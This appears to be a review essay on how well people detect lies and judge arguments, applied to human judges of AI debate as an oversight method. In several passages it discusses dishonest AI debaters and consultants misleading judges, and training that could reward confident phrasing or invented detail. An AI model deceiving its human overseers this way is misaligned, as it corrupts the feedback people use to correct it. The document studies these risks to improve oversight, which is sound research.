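# How well people evaluate arguments and detect deception, and what this predicts about human judges of AI debates

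## What does judging an AI debate ask of a person?

AI debate is a procedure for supervising AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a person, the judge, decides which of them is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They noted that people can demonstrate simple tasks and can judge some tasks they are unable to perform. Someone who cannot do a backflip, for example, can still tell whether a robot has done one. But some answers contain flaws too subtle for a person to spot unaided. For these, they suggested having a second system look for the flaw, which leaves the person the easier job of deciding whether the flaw is real.

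How much easier the job becomes depends partly on how well people who don't know the answer can tell which of two informed speakers to believe. Psychologists and legal scholars have studied this for decades.

### The procedure

In the version of debate that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two systems see a question and each chooses an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge then names a winner. One side's win is the other's loss, so neither gains by letting an opponent's mistake pass. Experimenters more often assign the answers, giving the true one to one system (the honest debater) and a false one to the other (the dishonest debater), so that they can check whether the judge picked the true answer.

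In an invented case, two debaters argue about why a town closed its bridge in March. Both have read the council's file, which is hundreds of pages long, but the judge has not. The honest debater says that inspectors found corrosion, and the dishonest debater blames a flood. The dishonest debater opens with a genuine quotation showing that the bridge shut on 14 March, two days after the river peaked. The honest debater quotes a closure order that an engineer signed on 2 March. The dishonest debater replies that this order only kept lorries off the bridge, and that the flood forced the full closure. The honest debater then quotes the order's wording: "closed to all traffic from 14 March, owing to corrosion". The judge can now settle the matter without opening the file, because the order for a full closure was signed ten days before the river peaked.

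The judge here compared two dates and noticed that nothing backed the claim about lorries. Neither step was difficult or required any knowledge of corrosion. But the verdict depended on the honest debater finding the order. If the debater had offered general remarks about the bridge's age instead, a careful judge might reasonably have accepted the flood explanation.

The full case for either answer is a tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows one branch of it. Irving and colleagues argue that one branch is enough when the debaters are strong, since a debater with a better branch available would have taken it. They support this with an analogy from the theory of computation, in which the judge is a fast procedure J that checks statements and never errs. On its own, J can answer only easy questions. If one adviser may supply evidence x, J can settle questions of the form "there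 is an x such that J(q, x) accepts", the class called NP. If an opponent may answer with y, the form becomes "there is an x such that for every y, J(q, x, y) accepts". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, J can judge every problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger than NP that includes perfect play in board games of limited length.

In one example, the debate is about how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number. A debater who lies about the total must also lie about the count in the lower or upper half of the range. The opponent points to the half with the false count, the debater splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and so on until the dispute is about a single number. The judge checks that the counts add up and whether that one number is prime.

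*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) replaces the infallible J with a person who makes mistakes. Its proofs therefore have to account for two error rates: how often a check lets a false claim pass, and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Neither rate can be derived mathematically, so both have to be measured.

### From verdicts to training

Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. A system repeatedly debates a copy of itself, as Go programs learn by playing themselves, and each verdict serves as a reward that makes it more likely to argue in ways that win. Because human time is limited, they proposed training another model to predict people's verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. After training, the system can answer questions without debating.

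A judge's habits therefore matter beyond the debate at hand. If judges tend to favour confident phrasing, the system learns to phrase things confidently. Endorsing a wrong answer is also a worse mistake than rejecting a right one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the first teaches the system that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward. More feedback of the same kind does not solve the problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) states that human approval does not indicate correctness on open-ended tasks that are hard to supervise.

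The original proposal for AI debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) turned this into the hypothesis that if both debaters play as well as possible, each giving the argument that a person finds most convincing, the winning answers will be true and useful. Because training teaches debaters what convinces people and doesn't reward truth directly, the hypothesis holds only if true answers, when well defended, convince people more than false ones do. Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify the judge's strengths or weaknesses.

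"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (Irving and Askell, 2019) argues that machine-learning researchers need social scientists to run experiments on how people judge debates. AI systems of the time could not sustain a debate in ordinary language, so the paper proposes using people as both debaters and the judge to ask, "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?" A useful test needs skilled debaters, because a clumsy liar's defeat does not show that a practised liar would also lose. The debaters must know more than the judge, and the question needs a plausible false answer and a true answer that the experimenter knows and the judge does not. The judge must be able to check some facts, since nobody can usefully debate a coin toss that only the debaters saw. The liar should also have no "tells", such as hesitation or a change of voice, because an AI system may have none.

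Irving and Askell also tried a few debates informally. In one, on a question in theoretical computer science, the lay judge picked the liar because they misunderstood the question. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the misunderstanding. In a second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and that judge and several later readers of the transcript all identified the honest side. Two informal debates prove very little, but the first illustrates that a judge's other skills can help only if the judge understands the dispute.

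Language models can now debate at length, but researchers still treat the human side as unsolved. *Cognitive Science*, part of a 2025 research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes among its open problems how to limit systematic human error in training signals, and whether people could tell which copy of a strong model is correct if one copy pointed out the flaws in the other's argument. In a 2026 AISI paper, *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that human judgements enter at every stage of the training meant to make AI systems behave as people want, yet remain "strikingly under-examined". Of the five bottlenecks they list in human supervision, three bear directly on a debate judge: biased and context-sensitive judgement, limited attention, and the difficulty of verifying claims beyond one's own expertise. The other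 two are conflicting values and limited reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. Shi, Christ and colleagues likewise write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement".

### Whom to believe and what to believe

A judge can assess the speaker or the argument. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), an influential account of how people guard against misinformation, separates vigilance towards the source from vigilance towards the content. The first means asking whether a speaker is competent and honest, and the second means asking whether the claim itself deserves acceptance. The paper borrows an example from the philosopher Paul Grice, in which someone who sets out a logical argument expects listeners to accept the conclusion because of the premises, not on trust. In the bridge debate, a judge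 is assessing the source when they think the dishonest debater sounds evasive about the lorries, and the content when they compare the dates.

Different researchers study lie detection and argument evaluation. Social and forensic psychologists do most of the research on lie detection, typically by showing people true and false statements and counting how many they classify correctly. Psychologists of reasoning study how people evaluate arguments, and those who work on motivated reasoning study how prior beliefs affect those evaluations. Persuasion research covers both abilities, since its experiments vary who is speaking as well as what they say. Research on juries also covers both, because jurors must sometimes choose between expert witnesses whose claims they aren't qualified to check.

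Designers of debates try to focus the judge on content. The judge usually reads text, without seeing a face or hearing a voice. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) also held back each debater's speech until both were ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write theirs. Judges still form judgements about the source, however. AISI notes that laypeople can judge an expert's trustworthiness from the tone, confidence or crispness of a message, but leaves open whether AI systems give similar signals. Elasky and colleagues, who used AI models as judges, found that an AI critic helped only when the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify rather than merely summarising them as testimony.

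### Consultancy and information asymmetry

Researchers usually test whether debate helps by comparing it with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, one adviser, the consultant, tries to persuade the judge of an answer that is wrong half the time. The judge can question the consultant but hears from no opponent. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as each debater, so the judge gets the same amount of argument either way.

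Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chat assistants in which people rate answers and the system learns to produce answers they rate highly. If raters can't tell true answers from false ones, the system learns to sound truthful. Consultancy makes this danger explicit by instructing the adviser to mislead the judge half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. But ordinary assistants aren't told to mislead, so Elasky and colleagues prefer "open" consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it actually reached. Forced lying can make a consultant artificially weak, which makes debate look better than it should.

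The other common device is information asymmetry, in which the debaters can see material that the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues gave debaters the full text of science fiction stories averaging about 28,000 characters. The judge saw only a question with two possible answers, the arguments, and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. These quotations could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story per round. Judges could almost never guess the answer from general knowledge because the stories were fiction. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also hid the story from its judge to create a gap in knowledge that would not otherwise exist.

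Giving debaters information that the judge lacks is a convenient but imperfect substitute for giving them superior expertise. The right quotation can immediately close a gap in information, but it may not help a judge who has all the material and can't follow it. A layperson is in roughly this position with an advanced proof or a large computer program.

### How researchers score a judge

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is meaningful only when compared with chance. With two possible answers, guessing is right half the time on average. A judge who gets 12 verdicts out of 20 right has scored 60%, but someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in four. If the judge gets 120 out of 200 right, the score is still 60%, but luck is a very poor explanation for it.

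Accuracy also combines sensitivity and response bias. Sensitivity is how well a person separates true from false, or strong from weak. Response bias is a tendency to favour one answer whatever the evidence. In lie detection it usually takes the form of truth bias, which means judging more statements to be honest than the evidence warrants. Suppose a trusting judge, Ruth, and a suspicious judge, Tom, each assess 100 statements, of which 50 are lies.

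| | Truths accepted | Lies caught | Accuracy if 50 of 100 are lies | Accuracy if 10 of 100 are lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 80% | 40% | 60% | 76% |
| Tom | 40% | 80% | 60% | 44% |

Ruth and Tom have the same sensitivity and the same accuracy on the balanced set. Only the base rate, the share of statements that are lies, changes in the last column, and Ruth now looks far better than Tom although neither has changed. Wright, Berry and Bird (2013) warn lie-detection researchers about this confusion in *Deceptively simple*. In two of the experiments in *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues*, about a quarter of the statements were lies, so a participant who answered "honest" every time would have been right about 75% of the time without detecting a single lie.

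Signal detection theory separates sensitivity from bias. It uses the hit rate (the share of lies that the judge calls lies) and the false-alarm rate (the share of truths that the judge calls lies). A function z converts each rate into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. Sensitivity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), which is zero when the judge cannot tell lies from truths. Bias is c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. Ruth and Tom both have a d′ of about 0.59, but Ruth's c is about +0.55, a bias toward answering "truth", and Tom's is about −0.55, an equal bias toward answering "lie".

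In a debate with assigned answers, one side is always wrong, so a judge cannot believe both. Any bias must take another form, such as favouring whoever speaks first or the answer the judge already held. In consultancy, where the judge hears only one adviser, truth bias can have its full effect. A judge who always believes the consultant scores 50% when the consultant is wrong half the time. If the consultant were right nine times in ten, the same judge would score 90% and never catch an error. Shi and colleagues observed a real case of this. With one form of AI assistance, the accuracy of majority answers from small groups of raters rose slightly overall, from 62.5% to 64.5%, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions the AI model got wrong, where a human supervisor is most needed.

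Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. A well-calibrated judge is right about 80% of the time when 80% confident. Michael and colleagues asked judges for probabilities and scored them by the logarithm (base 2) of the probability they gave to the true answer, less a small penalty for each extra round. Before the penalty, a judge who says 50% scores −1, and one who says 90% scores −0.15 when right and −3.32 when wrong, so overstating confidence lowers a judge's average score in the long run. A judge who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated if half the answers are true, but those verdicts don't help anyone tell which answers are true. Calibration matters more once confidence affects training. AISI asks whether giving more weight to confident verdicts would improve the training signal, which it could do only if confident judges also tend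 to be right.

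## How well do people tell lies from truth?

Psychologists have studied lie detection with much the same experiment since the 1940s. Some volunteers make statements, usually half of them false, and others say which ones are lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 published and unpublished reports, in which 24,483 people judged 6,651 statements by 4,435 speakers. On average, the judges classified 54% of statements correctly, four percentage points better than guessing.

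In a typical study reviewed by Bond and DePaulo, 41 people judged 16 statements, each from a different stranger. The statements lasted just under a minute, and most participants watched them on video with sound. Most participants were college students, who had to decide on the spot and rarely stood to gain anything by being right. Bond and DePaulo excluded studies in which participants already knew the speaker, had training in lie detection or could use an aid such as a polygraph.

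Participants recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, slightly worse than chance. They called about 56% of all statements honest, a mild truth bias. Accuracy varied little from study to study. Of 292 groups of participants, more than three-quarters averaged above 50%, but fewer than one in seven averaged above 60%. The best group reached 73%, but results far from the average came mainly from groups that made few judgements, where luck matters more. In the largest group, 161 people made 10,304 judgements and got 54.3% of them right.

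Bond and DePaulo found that people can tell lies from truth better than by guessing. Relative to how much judgements differ from person to person, the gap between judgements of truths and lies was about 0.4 standard deviations, which is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. However, a single judgement is only four percentage points more accurate than a guess.

### Medium, preparation and expertise

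Bond and DePaulo also compared studies by how participants received the statements, whether speakers had time to prepare, and whether the participants' jobs exposed them to lies. The table gives the averages.

| | Correct verdicts | Statements called honest |
|---|---|---|
| Video without sound | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| Sound only | 53.0% | 58.8% |
| Video with sound | 54.0% | 56.3% |
| Speaker unprepared | 53.2% | 56.3% |
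| Speaker prepared | 53.7% | 55.5% |
| Lay participants | 53.3% | 55.7% |
| Professionals | 54.5% | 52.3% |

A study of police officers may differ from a study of students in many ways besides the participants' jobs. Experiments that changed only one condition are better evidence, and their results are slightly different.

In those experiments, people were least accurate when they watched silent video. People who read a transcript did better, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who both saw and heard the speaker. Judges should therefore lose little accuracy by reading a debate instead of watching it. Readers were also less trusting than viewers, although this finding comes from only five comparisons.

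In 15 studies that varied whether speakers could prepare, participants told lies from truths slightly better when the speaker had no time to prepare, and prepared statements seemed more honest. In controlled comparisons, prior exposure to the speaker raised accuracy from 52% to 56%. Across studies, speakers with a strong motive to be believed looked less honest, whether or not they were lying.

In 19 studies, professionals such as police officers, psychiatrists and trial judges were about as accurate as lay people judging the same statements. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) compared students with police investigators on true and false confessions. The students were generally more accurate, while the investigators were more confident and more inclined to judge a confessor guilty. In a second experiment, Kassin and colleagues told participants that half of the confessions were true. This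 removed the investigators' bias toward guilty judgments, but it did not improve their accuracy or lower their confidence.

### Individual differences and confidence

If a few people were excellent lie detectors, an average of 54% would matter less, because supervisors could hire them as judges. Bond and DePaulo looked for such people in a second meta-analysis in 2008. Individuals barely differed in their ability to detect lies, as Hartwig and Bond (2011) report in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*

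A single study can easily make some people look like gifted lie detectors when they were only lucky. Suppose that all 41 participants in a typical study have the same 54% chance of judging any statement correctly. About three of them would still get at least 12 of their 16 verdicts right, a score of 75% or more, but they would probably do no better than anyone else on the next 16 statements.

Confidence isn't a reliable sign of a good judge either. DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997), in *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception*, combined 18 samples and found an average correlation of 0.04 between people's confidence and their accuracy, which was not significantly different from zero. Greater confidence was associated with believing speakers, whether or not they were telling the truth. People were also more confident when they had a closer relationship with the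 speaker.

That correlation compares people with one another, so it doesn't show whether a person's confident verdicts are more accurate than the same person's hesitant ones. *Confidence Can Be Used to Discriminate Between Accurate and Inaccurate Lie Decisions* addresses this question and finds that high-confidence decisions about whether someone is lying are more accurate than low-confidence ones. Signal detection theory predicts this result wherever people have some ability to tell lies from truth, because clearer evidence should make a verdict both more confident and more likely to be right. This matters for AISI's question about giving confident verdicts more weight in training, because the 1997 result counts against favouring the judges who are most confident overall, but not against giving more weight to each judge's more confident verdicts.

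### Choosing between a liar and a truth-teller

In most of these experiments, people judged one statement at a time. A debate judge compares two speakers and knows that one of them is defending a false answer. Bond and DePaulo's averages allow a rough estimate of how well people would tell which of two speakers is lying.

On average, people judged 47% of lies and 39% of truths to be lies, which gives a sensitivity of d′ = z(0.47) − z(0.39) = −0.08 − (−0.28), or about 0.2. Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ separately for 207 groups of participants and got a mean of 0.24. Ruth and Tom, the invented judges who scored 60% on a balanced set of statements, had a d′ of 0.59.

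If a person hears one lie and one truth and picks the speaker who seems more dishonest, the chance of picking the liar is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a probability. The √2 appears because the person's impressions of both speakers are noisy, so the difference between them is noisier than either one alone. A d′ of 0.2 gives Φ(0.14), or about 56%, and Bond and DePaulo's own 0.24 gives about 57%.

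This calculation assumes that a person's impressions of liars and truth-tellers follow bell curves with the same spread, that their impression of one speaker doesn't affect their impression of the other, and that they have no preference for either position. Truth bias then has no effect, since it favours both speakers equally. The small improvement on 54% comes from judging two statements instead of one.

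Debaters, however, answer each other. The honest debater in the bridge example won by producing an order that contradicted the other side, and the calculation doesn't account for rebuttals like that. The 56% estimate is best read as a prediction for judges who learn no more from an exchange of arguments than from two unrelated statements by strangers. For judges to do better, the debate has to make the content easier to judge.

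With sensitivity this low, even confident judgments would often be wrong. Suppose that half of all statements are lies and a speaker makes an unusually strong impression, two standard deviations from the point where lies and truths are equally likely. Under the same assumptions, a judgment based on that impression would be right only about 60% of the time.

### Wrong cues or weak cues?

When asked how to spot a liar, people most often say that liars avoid eye contact. This was the most common belief in 51 of the 58 countries covered by one survey, yet liars do not look away more than truth-tellers. People may fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong signs, but there may also be few signs to find, in which case better-informed observers would fail too.

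Hartwig and Bond tested the two explanations with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to describe how people judge something they cannot observe directly. In lie detection, a listener infers a lie from cues such as hesitation or missing detail. The model uses two correlations for each cue, one with actual lying and one with people's judgements that someone is lying. For example, liars tend to give less detail (a correlation of −0.20), and people tend to suspect speakers who give less detail (−0.37).

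The two sets of correlations matched fairly well, which suggests that people were looking for roughly the right signs. The correlation between the two sets was 0.59 across 57 cues, and 0.72 in 25 samples where researchers had measured both in the same study. People's intuitive judgements are apparently better than their stated theories. Eye contact had only a weak relationship with their verdicts (−0.15), despite what people say in surveys. They were much more suspicious of speakers who seemed incompetent or ambivalent, or whose stories seemed implausible.

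The cues were only weakly related to lying. On average, ignoring direction, a cue had a correlation of about 0.09 with lying and 0.25 with being judged a liar. Most of the cues people relied on were related to lying in the direction they assumed, but much less strongly than they assumed.

Hartwig and Bond then broke accuracy down into three factors. They measured it as the correlation between actual lying and judged lying, which is typically 0.21:

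accuracy = (how well cues predict lying) × (how well cues predict judgements) × (how well the two predictions match)

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The first factor describes the task and is by far the lowest. The second is below 1 partly because people use cues inconsistently. The third is close to 1, so people give the cues roughly the right relative importance. With perfect consistency and perfect weights, the last two factors would be 1, but the correlation would still be only 0.36. In 249 studies of other kinds of judgement, cues predicted the truth with an average correlation of 0.80, and people's accuracy averaged 0.56.

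The 0.93 is less certain than the other numbers. Hartwig and Bond calculated it by dividing 0.21 by the other two factors, rather than measuring it, and this assumes that the errors in the two predictions are unrelated. If those errors are as closely related as they usually are in other kinds of judgement, the match falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. That would make the wrong-cues explanation more plausible, but would not change the estimate of 0.36, which comes directly from 59 samples of speakers.

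Hartwig and Bond concluded that making liars and truth-tellers behave more differently would improve lie detection more than teaching observers which cues to watch. For a debate, this favours rules that expose the problems in a false answer over advice to judges about how liars sound. Their model covers only the cues that researchers had coded, mostly features of behaviour and speech, which are a different kind of evidence from a fact that contradicts the speaker's story.

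### Truth bias and the base rate

Bond and DePaulo's average of 54% comes mainly from studies in which half of the statements were lies. As with Ruth and Tom, a different mixture would change the score. Suppose people with these average rates judge 1,000 statements, 900 of them honest. They correctly accept 61% of the honest ones (549) and catch 47% of the lies (47), so they get 596 right, or about 60%. If only 100 of the statements are honest, they get 61 truths and 423 lies right, or about 48%.

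The 60% accuracy in this example is well below the 90% that people would reach by believing every statement. They call 398 statements lies, but only 47 of those are lies, so a verdict of "lie" is right about 12% of the time. In studies with equal numbers of lies and truths, Bond and DePaulo found that such verdicts were right 56% of the time.

These calculations assume that people are equally suspicious in every setting. Bond and DePaulo doubted that this holds outside the laboratory, because people have some idea where lies are common and liars can choose targets who trust them.

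Truth bias is central to communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory. According to the theory, people normally believe a statement without considering whether it is honest. They consider this only when something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive to lie, a clash with known facts or a warning from someone else. If they then find enough evidence, they conclude that the speaker is lying, and otherwise they go back to believing. Levine regards this as sensible, because most statements are honest and checking all of them would make conversation unworkable. But it also means that people miss most lies that give no cause for suspicion.

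If truth-default theory is right, the standard experiment differs from daily life because it asks people to judge honesty, which they seldom do unprompted, and because it makes lies far more common than usual. Bond and DePaulo likewise suspected that truth bias is stronger in daily life than in the laboratory. Of the 384 groups of participants they analysed, 343 judged equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses their data from the perspective of truth-default theory and examines the consequences of this even split. The "veracity effect" is the gap between accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies, which averaged 61% and 47% in the original analysis. Studies that use only one ratio of lies to truths cannot show how much that gap affects overall accuracy when the ratio changes.

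Bond and DePaulo explained the bias differently, arguing that people apply a double standard to lying. People excuse their own lies as harmless but imagine other liars as anxious and ashamed. Few real liars look that way, so they pass as honest. People are also reluctant to call a statement a lie because it implies that the speaker is a liar, which is a serious charge. Consistent with this, people who talked with a speaker judged that speaker more honest than onlookers did.

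Street, the psychologist who proposed the "adaptive lie detector" account, argues that truth bias doesn't show that people are gullible. In this account, people use good evidence about a statement when they have it and otherwise make an informed guess from what they know of the situation. Most people are usually honest, so the guess is usually "honest", but it should change to "lie" where lying is common. Consistent with this account, Kassin and colleagues' investigators lost their bias towards guilt once they knew that half of the confessions were true. This finding doesn't refute Levine's theory, which also allows new information to change how suspicious people are.

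On either account, what people know about their situation affects how much they believe. A consultancy judge may know how often the adviser is wrong, but someone using an ordinary AI assistant isn't warned in this way. Suspicion alone doesn't make people more accurate, though. In Bond and DePaulo's data, groups that caught more lies also tended to disbelieve more truths (accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths correlated at −0.53). Groups differed mostly in how suspicious they were, not in how well they could tell lies from truths.

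### What the standard experiment leaves out

Outside the laboratory, people seldom discover a lie by watching the liar. In a 2002 study, Levine and colleagues asked people to recall a lie they had detected. Few had noticed anything in the liar's behaviour at the time. Most found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from other people. Bond and DePaulo cited this study when they listed the weaknesses in lie-detection research. The standard experiment gives judges no time to gather information, hides speakers' motives and makes them lie on request, even those who would normally refuse.

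Bond and DePaulo were nonetheless sceptical of repeated claims that correcting some flaw in earlier methods had raised accuracy. They thought chance was the most plausible explanation for the occasional score of about 70%. Later studies that gave people context, better questions or a single cue to rely on have reported scores in that range more regularly.

People can detect lies better when they know the context. If a student says he was in the library until eleven on Sunday night, a stranger hears nothing wrong, but another student at the same university may know that the library closes at six. *Putting the detective work in lie detection* (Social Science Space, 2015) describes a 2001 study in which students' accuracy rose from near chance to 69% when the interviews concerned issues on their own campus. Levine says in the same article that useful context can raise accuracy to as much as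 75%.

Much of the evidence comes from ten studies that Blair, Levine and Shaw published in 2010. In all but one, they varied only the contextual information that participants received, so differences in the speakers' behaviour could not explain the results. Participants with meaningful context did significantly better than chance. This account of the design comes from Reid's *Research confirms detection of deception substantially better than chance* (2010). Reid sells interrogation training and has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the design does address the objection that some liars are easier to read. Participants who know the context can compare a claim with information outside it, as the judge did with the dates in the bridge example.

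**Questions.** In most lie-detection studies, participants watch a recording and look for signs of lying. Levine's team objects that real interrogators ask suspects questions designed to bring out the truth (summarised in Jarrett, 2014, *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*). In *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014), an expert interviewed 33 people and judged all of them correctly. When 136 students watched recordings of the interviews, they got 79.1% right, although they asked no questions themselves.

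The students' result is more useful than the perfect score, which came from one interviewer. Someone who is right 90% of the time would also judge 33 people in a row correctly about once in 32 attempts. The students had no special skill and only watched, like participants in the standard experiment, yet they did far better than 54%. This suggests that the expert's questions drew out answers that ordinary people could evaluate. In a debate, the opposing debater can do some of this questioning for the judge.

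But being able to ask questions is not enough. Bond and DePaulo found no significant difference in accuracy between people who talked with the speaker and people who only looked on. Levine, Blair and Clare report six studies in *Diagnostic Utility* in which small changes to the questions moved accuracy well above or well below chance. With useful questions, both students and experienced judges exceeded 70% in the first three studies. In the fourth and fifth, the questioning made the answers misleading and lowered accuracy. In *Active Deception Detection*, Levine (2014) accordingly defines the active approach as seeking facts to check, cues that appear only under the right prompting, and honest admissions. He notes that most research finds people only slightly better than chance whether their role is active or passive.

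Much of this evidence on context and questioning comes from Levine and his collaborators. The large improvements depend on context or questions that the researchers chose because they expected them to be informative. The studies show that people can use good evidence about honesty when they have it, but don't establish how often they will have it.

Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, told people to judge statements only by how detailed they were, and gave them no context or questions. They reasoned that people go wrong when they try to combine many weak and conflicting cues, and that detail is one of the few useful ones.

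In the first of nine studies, 39 students read accounts of what someone had been doing on a university campus. Some writers described what they had really done, while others were covering up a mock theft of an exam they had just carried out. Students who judged honesty in any way they liked could not tell the two groups apart, but those who rated only whether the details could be checked, for instance against a security camera or a witness, gave clearly higher ratings to the honest accounts. The second and third studies repeated this with 338 people and added a group that rated only how detailed each account was. The researchers then used a rating cut-off from one study to classify the statements in the other as honest or deceptive. Ratings of detail or verifiability classified 65–70% of statements correctly, compared with 50–52% for unrestricted judgements of honesty.

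In these early studies, the participants only rated detail, and the researchers drew the conclusions about honesty. In the sixth study, which came closer to real use, four interviewers questioned 44 people, scored each account for detail from 0 to 10, and accepted as truthful any account that scored six or more. They correctly classified 91% of the truth-tellers and 67% of the liars, or 79% overall. A seventh study confirmed that the choice of cue matters. Ratings of detail separated truths from lies by 1.73 standard deviations, while ratings of how much speakers averted their eyes separated them by only 0.21.

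The last two studies tested whether using one cue is better than using several. One group used detail alone, while another also considered emotion, unexpected complications and admissions of forgetting. The group using detail alone was more accurate, with 58.9% correct against 54.3% in the eighth study and 66.4% against 59.1% in the ninth, which had 405 participants.

Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated this comparison with 549 new participants, and the advantage mostly disappeared. People who used detail alone, without an explicit rule for turning their rating into a verdict, scored 62.4%, slightly below the 64.2% of those who used several cues, so the eighth study failed to replicate. People who used detail alone with an explicit rule, as in the ninth study, scored 67%. Zickfeld and Elbæk count that as a successful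 replication, but the lead over using several cues had shrunk from about seven points to about three, and in one of their statistical tests the data were only slightly more probable if the lead was real than if there was none.

The replication weakens the claim that people should ignore all cues but one. It is more consistent with the modest claim that paying attention to content helps, because all three groups did so and scored above 60%. The materials may also have made the lies easier to detect. In the transcripts from Verschuere and colleagues' fourth study, trained coders found that truthful accounts were richer in detail by 0.96 standard deviations. The average correlation of −0.20 in Hartwig and Bond's data corresponds to a difference of only about 0.4 standard deviations.

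Liars can also supply detail. In these experiments, researchers told speakers to lie about recent events that a truth-teller could easily describe. Verschuere and colleagues expect liars with more at stake to add details to make their stories more credible. A debater rewarded for winning during training would have the same reason to add them, and a judge who relied on the amount of detail would then reward made-up details unless they could check them.

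## Are people better at judging arguments than at making them?

In most lie-detection experiments, speakers describe what they did or saw, and listeners can do little more than judge whether the story sounds right. Debaters also give reasons, which a listener can examine without trusting the speaker. In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) argue that people are good at evaluating reasons. According to their argumentative theory, human reasoning evolved mainly to produce arguments that persuade others and to evaluate other people's arguments. The theory predicts that people evaluate others' arguments more fairly and carefully than they produce their own. If that is right, a layperson who could not have come up with the case for an answer may still be able to judge it.

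### The argumentative theory

The theory starts from the premise that speakers and listeners will keep communicating only if both benefit. But speakers can often gain by misleading their listeners. Some animal signals are hard to fake, because only a strong stag can grow large antlers, for example. People can lie with almost no effort, so listeners need the epistemic vigilance that Sperber and colleagues described, which includes checking whether a claim fits what they already believe.

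Vigilance also leads people to reject surprising claims that are true. When people have no other information, they give their own opinion more weight than other people's. In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) call this tendency conservatism. A speaker who is right but whom the listener doesn't trust therefore needs another way to convince them.

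An argument can persuade a listener who doesn't trust the speaker's judgement. The speaker starts from premises that the listener already accepts, or will accept, and shows that it would be inconsistent to accept them and reject the conclusion. *The Argumentative Theory* (Mercier, 2016) gives an example in which Sarah plans to take subway line A and Martin tells her to take line B. She may well ignore him, but if he adds that line A wasn't working this morning, she will probably change her plans. She no longer has to trust his judgement about routes, although she still has to take his word that the line was down. In the bridge debate, genuine quotations from the council's file removed the need to take a speaker's word for the facts.

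The rest of the theory follows from the fact that speakers and listeners want different things from an argument. A speaker who wants to persuade gains nothing by making the other side's case, so the theory predicts that people will produce one-sided arguments and put little effort into them. A listener could raise any of dozens of objections, and waiting to hear the actual one takes the speaker less effort than preparing for all of them. Listeners are misled if they accept bad arguments and miss something useful if they reject good ones, so the theory predicts that they will be both demanding and fair, especially when they disagree with the conclusion.

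When psychologists asked people to defend their views on questions such as why children fail at school, most gave superficial arguments and few anticipated any objections. But when mock jurors who had chosen a verdict heard a different one proposed, nearly all could argue against it. Participants could find counterarguments, but seldom looked for any against their own position.

### Four cards and a rule

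The best-known evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. People must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

Many people choose E alone, or E and 4. The correct answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. The E might have an odd number behind it, and the 7 might have a vowel behind it. The K doesn't matter because the rule concerns only vowels, and the 4 doesn't matter because the rule allows either a vowel or a consonant behind it.

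About one person in ten solves the Wason selection task alone. In *Collaborative reasoning* (Moshman and Geil, 1998), students discussed it in small groups, and about 75% of the groups got it right. The correct answer is hard to find but easy to defend, since "if there's an A behind the 7, the rule is false" is almost the whole argument.

The groups seem to have done more than copy their best member. If each person has a 10% chance of solving the puzzle alone, about 41% of groups of five (1 − 0.9⁵) will include at least one solver. If each has a 20% chance, the figure is 67%. For 75% of groups to succeed, some must have worked out the answer together. In Moshman and Geil's experiment, some groups did succeed although no member had started with the right answer.

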